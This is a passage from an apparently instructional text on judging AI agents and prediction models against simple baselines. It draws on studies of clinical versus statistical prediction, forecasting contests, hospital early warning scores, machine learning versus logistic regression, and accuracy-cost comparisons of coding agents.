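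The same study suggests that choosing the inputs can matter more than weighting them. An older rule of Goldberg's added three of the 11 questionnaire scores and subtracted two others, with no weights. It scored 0.44, almost as high as the best possible weights on all 11 scores, and higher than any of the 29 psychologists, the best of whom scored 0.39. Goldberg had used the same collection of patients when deriving the rule, so the 0.44 may slightly overstate its accuracy.

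Some of the other numbers in the table are less reliable. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 with faculty ratings comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale, and a correlation from so few people could easily be off by 0.2. The sample also includes only students the committee had admitted, so nobody could check whether it was right about the applicants it rated lowest. This makes the committee look less accurate than it was, and probably lowers its score more than the formula's.

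### Broken legs and other objections

Meehl gave the best-known argument against formulas. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and it is right most weeks. This week the professor has broken a leg. Anyone who knows this will ignore the formula and predict correctly that the professor won't go. The formula misses this because no sensible developer would have included broken legs as an input.

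Meehl accepted the example but doubted that it helps experts much in practice. A broken leg is unusual evidence because nobody disputes it and it almost settles the outcome by itself. Most reasons people find for overriding a formula are weaker. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

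A reviewer who overrides a formula can easily make the results less accurate. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer reverses 100 of its answers. If the reviewer picks cases no better than chance, 70 of the reversed answers were right and 30 were wrong, so the number of right answers falls by 40. The reviewer breaks even only if half of the reversed answers were wrong. True broken legs, cases in which the formula omits a decisive fact, meet that standard but are rare. If there are five among the 1,000 cases, and the formula is wrong in all five, a reviewer who reverses only those five answers raises accuracy from 70% to 70.5%.

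The broken-leg example is still the best argument for using an agent alongside a formula. A language model can read a page of notes in every case and find a fact that the formula has no field for. To show that an agent helps in this way, a developer would record each time it overrode the formula and count how many of those overrides turned out better than the formula's answer.

People can have an advantage when they notice things that never reach the record, such as a patient looking grey or a student losing interest, but extra information has not reliably helped experts in the studies. Sarbin's counsellors had interviewed the students and gained nothing from it. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when interviews were part of the evidence. A formula can also use people's impressions. In an early study of psychiatric patients who had received shock therapy,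 the formula combined the same loose impressions that the staff used and clearly beat the staff's predictions.

Critics also point out that formulas depend on experts to choose the inputs. Dawes agrees, and considers choosing them an expert's real skill. In Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded what they saw feature by feature, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long patients survived. The recorded features did predict survival once a regression combined them, so the doctors had noticed what mattered but combined it poorly.

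Finally, the tasks may not represent what experts do. A psychologist rarely has to sort strangers by 11 printed numbers. Dawes answers that critics had 25 years to reverse the result with better experts or more realistic tasks, and had not done so. The closest they came was a study by Robert Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and formulas that copied their judgments were right about 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, most of the formulas beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, though it is easier to pick the best ratio once the outcomes are known. Both analyses also used a sample in which half the firms went bankrupt, a far higher share than among a bank's usual borrowers.

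In Recht's more useful account of the limits, Meehl's result applies when there are few possible outcomes and the data is machine-readable. Predicting a default or a readmission meets both conditions, but writing software meets neither, so the record of formulas against experts is no reason to doubt an agent at that task.

### Where a language model belongs

The debate between formulas and experts was about how a method combines information, so a language model does not count as a formula just because it is software. A model that reads a file and gives a verdict has no explicit rule that anyone can inspect. Its answer may change if the facts appear in a different order, if someone runs it twice, or if the provider replaces the model. In these respects it resembles the experts in Meehl's studies.

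Language models don't necessarily share the experts' poor record. None of the 136 studies tested one, and some reasons for the experts' results don't apply to them. Boredom can make an expert inconsistent, but a model can apply the same checklist to the ten-thousandth file as to the first. Only tests can show whether it weighs evidence well.

Variation between runs is the easiest weakness to fix, because a developer can run a model several times and average its answers. Goldberg did something similar by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, which raised accuracy from 0.28 for a typical individual to 0.35. A formula that copied this average scored 0.33. Copying no longer helped because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

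The gain will probably be smaller than Goldberg's. Twenty-nine people have different blind spots, so their errors partly cancel out, whereas repeated runs of one model share the same blind spots. Different models may also be too similar for combining them to help. In a 2026 test on a football tournament, six leading AI systems agreed with each other far more often than they were right, and taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy. On average, they picked the correct result in 63.9% of matches, the same as always picking the bookmaker's favourite.

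Goldberg's method is also an easy way to check any agent that outputs a score. A developer can fit a weighted sum of the agent's inputs to its scores, then compare how well the sum and the agent predict real outcomes on new cases. If the sum does as well, the agent's reasoning has not made its predictions more accurate than a simple formula using the same inputs.

### Patient records

The most direct way to ask Meehl's question today is to give a language model and a statistical method the same hospital records. Brown and colleagues did this in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models* (2025). They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The records came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a public database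 of hospital stays in Boston. The trees made more accurate predictions and were better calibrated.

Both language models are several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. But a better model wouldn't automatically remove the cause of the trees' advantage. The trees had learned how often each outcome occurred at the hospital from thousands of its earlier patients, while a model that sees one patient's file has to guess those rates. A current agent with access to the hospital's past records could close this gap by fitting a regression itself. It would then be using a formula, and the useful comparison would be with one built by the hospital's own analysts.

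Language models have done better at reading patient records than at predicting outcomes. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), Hegselmann and colleagues wrote patients' records out as text, used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on the numbers. Across 15 prediction tasks, this method often matched or beat another team's model built specifically for hospital records. The same division of labour worked for Einhorn's doctors, who described each case and left a formula to combine the details.

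### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test whether agents can predict events such as elections, company results and central bank decisions. A hit rate alone doesn't show how skilled a forecaster is, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that being right every time about whether the sun will rise is unimpressive. Organisers therefore score forecasters against each other on the same questions.

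The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The bots' progress has been fast but uneven:

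| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a buyer can't assume that an ordinary forecasting agent is as good as a professional. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

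Bots have done even better in another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing agents, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

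These contests compare agents with people, so a win does not show that an agent beats a simple rule. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes it possible to test that. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price acts as a probability. Forecasters can see the current price, so anyone can produce a forecast without skill by copying it.

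In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *The copier line*, an analysis from August, compared 527 of the benchmark's forecasters with the market price instead. Of these, 442 (84%) scored worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system can therefore match some of the best human forecasters without measurably improving on the market price it was given.

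Copying the market price is a very strong baseline, because the price already combines the judgements of many people with money at stake. Most questions that a company or government wants answered have no market price. An agent that is as accurate as market prices where they exist might be valuable where they don't, but we can't tell this from its market scores if it got them by staying close to the price.

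Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the institute, makes a similar complaint. It argues that an AI tied to the market will move whenever the market moves, and cites a US Federal Reserve question on which superforecasters rightly ignored a swing in the news. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it admits that its own comparison with language models covers few questions. It also cites Metaculus as saying that professionals lead the bots "by a large margin", which was no longer true in spring or summer 2026.

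Agents have a mixed record against plain statistical rules. *How the five AIs actually did*, a blog post by omgmog, compares five language models' predictions for 72 football matches with those of a 20-line program that looked up the teams' rankings. Four of the models scored 62 to 67 points, beating the program's 59, while GPT-5.5 scored 52. The top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, finished eight points ahead of the program because it predicted three more exact scores. With so few matches, a couple of late goals could have changed the order.

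### Trading

For a trading agent, the simple rule is buy-and-hold, which means buying shares on the first day and selling them on the last. Suppose an agent earns 12% in a year when the market rises 20%. Its developer can truthfully advertise a 12% profit, but a customer who bought and held the same shares would have earned more and paid fewer fees. An agent that often holds cash in a rising market falls behind in this way.

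*StockBench* (2025) gave agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 a simulated portfolio and real market data. It concluded that most of them struggled to beat buy-and-hold, though several earned higher returns or managed risk better. The test covered only a few months, so one or two lucky trades could decide whether an agent looked skilful.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) took trading strategies that had done well in their developers' own tests and retested them over longer periods and on many more shares. Most of the reported advantage disappeared. The strategies took too little risk when the market rose, so they fell behind buy-and-hold, and too much when it fell, so they lost heavily. Tests on past prices can also overstate a language model's performance through a form of leakage, because its training text may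 include news of what happened next.

Newer agents may have done better. The founders quoted in Astral Codex Ten say their forecasting systems have beaten markets, but they offer no controlled comparison with buy-and-hold. They could settle the matter by publishing each trade as they make it, alongside an index fund's return over the same days.

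## Choosing the baselines

Buy-and-hold is the obvious baseline for a trading agent. Most other agents have several possible baselines, and a developer who chooses among them can usually find one that the agent beats. It is safer to start with the full range of alternatives, from doing nothing to whatever people do now.

### A ladder of baselines

Suppose an insurer is considering an agent that reads claims and decides which ones to send to a fraud investigator. It could compare the agent with any of these:

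| Baseline | In this example | If the agent wins | If the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing, or always giving the same answer | Send no claims to the investigator | The agent does something useful, though a one-line rule might do as much | The agent does harm, or the measure rewards inaction |
| A fixed rule or points score | Send claims above $5,000 made within 60 days of buying the policy | The task needs more than a few obvious facts | The rule is better, and costs almost nothing to run |
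| Regression or boosted trees on the same data | Train a model on past claims and their outcomes | The agent finds something that ordinary statistics misses | The agent's reading and reasoning add no accuracy |
| One model call | Give the same language model the file and ask once for a verdict | The extra steps and tools help | The scaffold is wasted effort or gets in the way |
| A scripted workflow | A program fetches the policy and past claims, then calls the model at two set points | Letting the model choose its own steps helps | The developer should fix the order of the steps |
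| Usual practice | Claims staff decide, using their existing software | The insurer is better off on whatever it measured | The insurer should keep what it has |

The baselines are ordered roughly from least work to most, and accuracy does not always rise in that order. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent and the investigator has time to look at 60. Picking 60 at random would catch about two frauds. Say the fixed rule catches 12, the single model call 15, the staff 17, the boosted trees 19, the scripted workflow 20 and the agent 21. The insurer could truthfully report that the agent catches four more frauds than its staff, but the workflow catches three more, and the boosted trees catch two more at a fraction of the cost. The agent beats the workflow by only one claim, which could easily be luck. These results support replacing the current procedure, but they don't support choosing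 an agent as the replacement.

When a formula can't do the task, as in software repair, evaluators can still compare the agent with a single model call, a script, and the programmers who currently fix the bugs. A baseline that does nothing is also worth including, even when it looks silly, because it passes some tasks on some benchmarks.

### Picking the strongest affordable baseline in advance

Few teams can run every comparison. A team that claims an organisation is better off with the agent has to test the agent against usual practice. The team should then add the strongest simple alternative it can build properly. A rule or a single model call may take an afternoon. A regression may take a few days, provided the organisation has records of past outcomes. A scripted workflow takes longer to build from scratch, but a team with a finished agent already has most of the prompts and tools.

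The type of data suggests which baseline will be strongest. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that logistic regression tends to do well on typical clinical tables, which have few inputs, noisy values, a yes-or-no outcome and a modest number of patients. More flexible methods need more data. In one study they cite, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) needed more than 20 times as many events per input as a regression to give stable results. Machine learning is clearly better with images and free text. A team should therefore focus its baseline work on a regression or boosted trees if its agent reads a table of numbers, and on a single model call or a workflow if its agent reads letters.

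The team should choose the baseline before it sees the results, because otherwise luck will influence the choice. On 200 test tasks, the measured success rate of a method that truly succeeds 60% of the time will typically be off by about 3.5 points. If the team runs five such baselines, each on its own 200 tasks, and reports only the lowest score, that score will average about 56%. An agent that also succeeds 60% of the time will then seem about four points better when it is no better. If all the baselines run on the same tasks, their scores partly rise and fall together, which reduces the false gain but does not eliminate it.

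Choosing the highest of the five results would be unfair to the agent for the same reason. A team can still find its best baseline by trying the candidates on practice cases and running only the winner on the final test. It should also write down in advance the baseline's information and amount of tuning, the alert threshold, and the measure that decides the comparison.

### A points score against proprietary models

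A large hospital study shows how much can depend on the baseline. Nurses and doctors use early warning scores to spot patients on ordinary wards who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can calculate it by hand. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with three proprietary models and two other points-based scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

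A comparison of alerts has to put the thresholds on an equal footing. Edelson and colleagues started from a NEWS score of 5, which flagged about half of the readings taken in the 24 hours before a patient deteriorated. They set the other thresholds to match that sensitivity as closely as possible and then compared the share of correct alerts:

| Score | Type | AUROC | PPV, per reading | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught, of 16,693 |
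|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Boosted trees | 0.895 | 17.3% | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | Points score | 0.829 | 9.5% | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary model | 0.828 | 6.9% | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary model | 0.808 | 6.3% | 121,471 | 13,685 |

The free points score beat Epic's index at all seven campuses and tied with the Rothman Index, which the Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Patel and colleagues found that the outside results for Epic's index were close to the company's own figure, so a developer can report accuracy honestly and still sell something worse than a free alternative.

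NEWS did better than Epic's index per reading, but only slightly better per stay. Per reading, its alerts were correct about one and a half times as often. Per stay, staff using NEWS would check 8.2 flagged patients for each one who deteriorated, compared with 8.9 for Epic's index and 5.3 for eCART. Warning times differed more at a higher threshold, which Edelson and colleagues matched to the specificity of a NEWS score of 7. At that threshold, the median warning was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for Epic's index.

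The choice of points score also mattered. The Modified Early Warning Score, an older one, had an AUROC of only 0.757. If the study had used it as the only simple baseline, all three proprietary models would have looked like an improvement.

eCART was the clear winner, so complexity can pay. However, Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained clearance for eCART, and Churpek and a third member of the team, Carey, co-wrote the paper on its development. They had an interest in eCART winning and its commercial rivals losing. The strong result for NEWS is more convincing, because it made eCART's lead look smaller.

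The comparison may also have put Epic's index and the Rothman Index at a disadvantage. Both had run live, while Edelson and colleagues calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records. If a nurse saw a high live score and prevented a crisis, the study would count a useful warning as a false alarm. The ranking was similar whether or not a campus sent alerts to nurses' phones, which makes this a less likely explanation for the result.

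NEWS has not always performed better. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) compared it with Epic's index on 21,740 stays at the University of Michigan from 2019. Epic's index had a slightly higher AUROC when each reading was scored separately (0.763 against 0.745). When they used each patient's highest score during the stay, the gap shrank to 0.803 against 0.797, a difference that could be due to chance. Among 607 stays by patients with COVID-19, Epic's index had a clearer lead per reading (0.803 against 0.746). A hospital choosing between the two should compare them on its own patients.

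In Michigan, too, a boosted-tree model beat both, with an AUROC of 0.819 per reading. Cummings and colleagues had built the model themselves and trained it on earlier patients at the same hospital, which gave it an advantage.

Neither study shows why the boosted trees did better. eCART uses dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, including the fastest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. A plain regression on the same inputs might have achieved much of the same improvement. Without that comparison, a hospital knows that eCART beats NEWS but not whether the improvement required boosted trees or just more information about each patient.

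### Machine learning against logistic regression

Medical researchers have compared machine learning with logistic regression many times. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that tried both on the same clinical question, with 282 comparisons of AUROC in total.

The review checked each comparison for five signs of unfairness:

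- The validation was biased or poorly described.
- Only one method had its inputs selected from the data beforehand.
- The two methods handled continuous measurements, such as age, differently.
- The two methods had different inputs to choose from.
- Only one method got a correction for the rarity of the outcome.

In the 145 comparisons with none of these signs, the average difference between machine learning and regression was zero. In the other 137, which include those too unclear to judge, machine learning did better on average. Against a regression with an AUROC of 0.75, the average gap in those 137 would give machine learning an AUROC of about 0.81. For the 145, the margin of error would put it between about 0.71 and 0.78, which rules out a large average advantage for machine learning but not a small one.

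Many of the regressions were probably weaker than they could have been, even in the comparisons that passed all five checks. An analyst can add curved relationships to a regression, such as a risk that rises at both low and high blood pressure, and interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Only seven of the 71 studies examined whether an input had a curved relationship with the outcome, and in 63 the researchers did not mention whether they had considered interactions.

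However, much of the machine learning in the review was basic by today's standards. Single decision trees were the most common method, and nearly all the neural networks had one hidden layer. The typical study had only 1,250 patients. The review is strong evidence that machine learning doesn't automatically improve on regression, but weak evidence about modern methods trained on large datasets.

Later reviews have had mixed results, partly because they used different baselines. Across 14 studies, *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) found an average AUROC of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for the best machine learning model, not a significant difference. *Prediction of frailty in community older adults based on machine learning* found 0.785 for regression and 0.784 for machine learning. This is weak evidence that the two perform equally well,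 because the regression average came from only four models and its true value could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.96.

Machine learning did better in reviews where the baseline was usually an older score or staging system. *Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* found an average gain of 0.04 in five studies, three of which used the standard tumour stages as the main baseline. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 0.09 in 12 studies of blocked heart arteries. Nearly all of those studies used an established risk score as the baseline.

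Two of the 12 winning "machine learning" models were logistic regressions. Their success shows that a model fitted to recent patients can beat an old score, but it does not show whether a more complex method is needed. Across their wider set of studies, Guo and colleagues found average results of 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.79 for deep learning and 0.82 for one popular form of boosted trees. These averages come from different groups of patients, so they are only a rough guide.

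### When every method predicts badly

An agent may tie with a simple baseline because the agent is poor or because the data contain little information about the outcome. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers competed to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, such as school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. They had survey data on more than 4,200 American families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. All 160 submissions did poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

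The best submissions only modestly beat a linear regression with four inputs chosen by an expert in the field. The gains are also hard to compare across outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the simple models predicted some outcomes better than others, which left the complex models different amounts of room to improve.

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, repeated the exercise with 484 outcomes. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, drawing on more than 15,000 inputs. They picked the best method on one part of the data and scored it on another, so a lucky choice could not inflate the result. They measured performance with R², which compares a model with the simplest possible baseline,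 predicting the average for everyone. R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that only matches the baseline, and negative for a model that does worse.

Most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually predicted little better than a very simple one. Cantrell and colleagues did about as well as the top entries in the original contest, so the contestants probably hadn't missed a good standard method. But Cantrell's team has so far used only half the sample, 2,121 families, and only methods available in established software libraries. A larger dataset or a newer method might give better predictions.

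If an agent, a boosted-tree model and a four-input regression all predict equally badly, a better agent probably won't help much, and the organisation would do better to look for new information. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) did this in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewing 40 families at length to learn why their lives had been hard to predict.

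### Getting a language model to build the baseline

Building a good baseline takes skill, and a team that has spent months on an agent may have little time or enthusiasm left to do it. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build the baselines instead. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had each presented a new deep learning method in a leading scientific journal. They gave Claude Opus 5 the training data and asked it to write a program to perform the same prediction tasks.

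The program had 30 minutes to run, with no graphics processors and no pretrained models. The correct answers for the test cases stayed outside the system it ran on. Ellington and colleagues made five attempts at each task and measured how much of the published method's gain each program recovered:

Simple baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) ÷ (published method's score − trivial score)

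The trivial score comes from a fixed rule or from always giving the same answer. If the trivial score is 0.50, the published method scores 0.90 and the new baseline scores 0.88, the baseline recovers 0.38 of the published method's 0.40 gain over the trivial score, or 95%.

Across the 36 tasks, the typical automatic baseline recovered a median of 95.5% of the gain and a mean of 85.7%. It matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the gain on six. All six involved raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms, though the model did well on several other tasks of that kind. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions.

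These percentages depend on what the gain is measured against. Suppose 94% of cases have the same answer, a published method is right 96% of the time and a simple baseline 95%. The baseline has recovered half of the method's gain over always giving the common answer, but 98% of its gain over tossing a coin. The baselines were also not always simple. Of the 157 programs that worked, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used a neural network library. The model also had access to the published score for most tasks and may have been trained on some of the papers.

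Even so, the experiment weakens the excuse that a baseline would take too long to build. On a smaller set of nine tasks, removing the text of the paper only lowered typical recovery from 88% to about 83%, while removing the training data lowered it to 17%. An organisation that wants to check an agent's predictions this way mainly needs past cases with known outcomes. The experiment covered only prediction, so it doesn't show whether a language model could build a good scripted workflow for a task such as handling refunds.

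### When there seems to be no baseline

A team can often measure the old procedure from records and use it as the agent's baseline, even if nobody measured it at the time. The two hospital studies did this with NEWS, using stored vital signs to calculate what the score would have been at each moment.

The same approach works for office tasks. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices but never tracked how well its clerks did the job. It can work out the old cost from payroll and software bills. To estimate the old error rate, someone can recheck 200 random invoices from the months before the launch. If 14 contain mistakes, the old error rate was about 7%, with a likely range of 4% to 11%. Counting past complaints instead would miss every mistake that nobody noticed. The same person should check a sample of the agent's invoices by the same standard, ideally without knowing whether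 a clerk or the agent processed each one.

Timestamps can mislead because they may include waiting time as well as work. An invoice may have sat in a queue for three days before a clerk spent six minutes on it. An agent that finishes in two minutes has saved four minutes of work, and also three days of waiting if the supplier was waiting to be paid. The company should report the savings in work time and waiting time separately. The old figures should also come from the same kind of invoices that the agent handles, such as only standard ones.

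If the records are too poor, the company can run the old procedure in parallel, sending a random share of new invoices to the clerks and the rest to the agent. Random assignment also keeps changes in the invoices over time from biasing the comparison. Small differences take many cases to detect. If the clerks' true error rate is 7% and the agent's is 4%, the company would need about 900 invoices for each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

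Sometimes the agent does work that nobody did before, such as reading every supplier contract in a company that used to file them unread. The usual-practice baseline is then to do nothing, and the agent's benefit is the value of the problems it finds minus the cost of running it and checking its false alarms. The other baselines still apply, because a keyword search or a single model call per contract might find most of the same problems.

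### Signs of a weak baseline

A reader who can't rerun a comparison can still look for signs that it was unfair to the baseline. Unequal information is one of the easiest to spot. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* judged three of its 12 studies to be at high risk of bias, and all three had given machine learning and regression different inputs. An agent comparison has the same problem when the agent can look up a customer's whole history but the single model call gets only the latest message. A short script could fetch the history for both.

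Unequal effort is harder to see because papers often don't report it. For the most common machine learning methods in the review by Christodoulou and colleagues, at least half of the studies didn't make clear how the researchers had chosen the settings. With agents, it helps to ask how many versions of the prompt the team tried for the agent and for the baseline. If the team tried 60 for the agent and one for the baseline, part of the gain may come from the prompt and not from the agent's design.

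A comparison is also unfair if it sets the best of many candidates against a single baseline. Guo and colleagues took the highest-scoring machine learning model from each study that had tried several, which favours machine learning even if all the models are equally good. Some baselines were also designed for a different purpose. Two of their 12 comparisons used the Framingham Risk Score, which estimates the risk of future heart disease, to detect arteries that were already blocked.

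A very low score can be a sign that a baseline was badly built. A regression that does much worse than always predicting the average probably has a bug or far too many inputs, since a well-built one would predict close to the average when its inputs were useless. A standard baseline is also suspect if it scores far below what other teams got from it on the same data.

Weak baselines have misled researchers in several fields. Ellington and colleagues recount that other researchers managed to reproduce seven neural recommendation systems, and that simple methods could often beat six of them. In long-range forecasting, one-layer linear models beat the more complex neural networks tested against them on all nine datasets. In another test, five large biological models and two other deep learning models all failed to beat simple baselines at predicting how changing a gene affects a cell.

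A team that suspects its baseline is weak can spend another day improving it on practice cases. If the baseline's score rises sharply, the earlier version was too weak, and any gain measured against it overstates the agent's advantage.

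## Giving agent and baseline the same budget

Even a well-built baseline can lose unfairly if the agent gets more attempts. Many agents write an answer, check it and try again until the check passes or the money runs out. If the baseline gets only one attempt, nobody can tell how much of the agent's lead comes from its design and how much from retrying, which takes only a few lines of code.

### How much retrying can add

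Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of programming tasks in one try, and a reliable test shows whether each answer is right. On 1,000 tasks, the first try solves 600. A second try solves 60% of the remaining 400, or 240, and a third solves 96 of the remaining 160. The success rate rises from 60% to 93.6%. Because the model stops as soon as an answer passes, it makes 1,560 tries in total, or 1.56 per task. An elaborate agent that scored 90% would beat the model with one try by 30 points, but it would score 3.6 points below the same model with up to three tries.

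The calculation assumes that tries are independent, so the model still has a 60% chance on a task it has just failed. Usually some tasks are harder than others. If the model's chance is 90% on half the tasks and 30% on the other half, one try still solves 60% overall. Three tries solve 99.9% of the easy half but only 65.7% of the hard half, or 82.8% overall, with an average of 1.65 tries per task. In the extreme case, the model always solves the same 600 tasks and never solves the rest, so retrying adds cost without solving more tasks.

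Retrying also helps less when the test is unreliable. If the test passes every right answer but also half of the wrong ones, the loop often stops at a wrong answer, and three independent tries solve only 74.4% of tasks, compared with 93.6% with a perfect test. The loop should use only tests available in real use, never the hidden tests that decide the score.

Some tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a contract, have no test to check the answer. A developer can instead ask the model three times and take the majority answer. If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, at three times the cost. But voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right only 21.6% of the time. On the mixed set with chances of 90% and 30%, voting would score 59.4%, slightly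 below a single call.

### Retrying against elaborate agents

*AI Agents That Matter*, the 2024 paper whose simple agents beat many complex ones on HumanEval, used baselines of this kind. Each HumanEval problem came with example tests, and solutions were scored on separate tests. The retry baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when its code passed the example tests. The warming baseline did the same but gradually raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. The escalation baseline started with a small, cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

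The paper compared these with three published agents. LDB runs the code step by step to find bugs, Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed, and LATS searches through alternative programs. All the methods below used GPT-4 except escalation, which used it only as a last resort. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
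| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Reflexion and LATS were less accurate than a single call to GPT-4. LDB matched warming's accuracy but cost 2.6 times as much, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming. Escalation was less accurate than one GPT-4 call because a cheap model's faulty code sometimes passed the example tests, which ended the search too early. But with older versions of the GPT models, escalation was more accurate than a single GPT-4 call (87.6% against 86.5%) and cost a seventh as much.

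The problems are short, and the paper itself left open whether planning and reflection help with harder programming tasks.

### How to read an accuracy-cost plot

An accuracy-cost plot has cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best methods are towards the top left. A method is on the frontier if no other method is at least as accurate for less money. In the table above, retry is off the frontier because warming is cheaper and more accurate.

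A mix of two methods can beat a single call to GPT-4, even though no one method in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. A user who sent a random 76% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation would also spend $1.93, but would solve about 91.2% of problems, compared with 89.6% for the single call. Researchers therefore often draw the frontier as straight lines between methods and discard any method that falls below them.

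The slope of the frontier gives the price of each extra success. Moving from escalation to warming solves about 13 more problems for $2.18, or roughly 16 cents each. Moving from warming to LDB solves an extra 0.1% of problems for another $3.91, or about $24 per extra problem, and that 0.1% difference could easily be chance.

Readers should check whether the cost axis is logarithmic, because on a logarithmic axis the step from $2 to $20 looks no bigger than the step from 20 cents to $2. They should also check that the costs include failed runs, since customers pay for those too.

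### What extra spending buys

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) plotted accuracy against cost for nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It tested nine models in several scaffolds, and the 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The most expensive option was on the accuracy-cost frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

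They also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model generates before it answers. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, more effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

Elaborate scaffolds did better when designed for the task. A specialised scaffold beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons, so higher spending may explain part of the specialised scaffolds' lead. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the accuracy figures are out of date.

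Simple designs have also done well at judging agents' work. Developers of agents that operate smartphone apps often use a language model to decide whether the agent completed its task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six such judges on 931 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Their own simple judge gave a model 48 evenly spaced screenshots and the list of actions. The other five, adapted from existing benchmarks, added steps such as splitting the task into subgoals.

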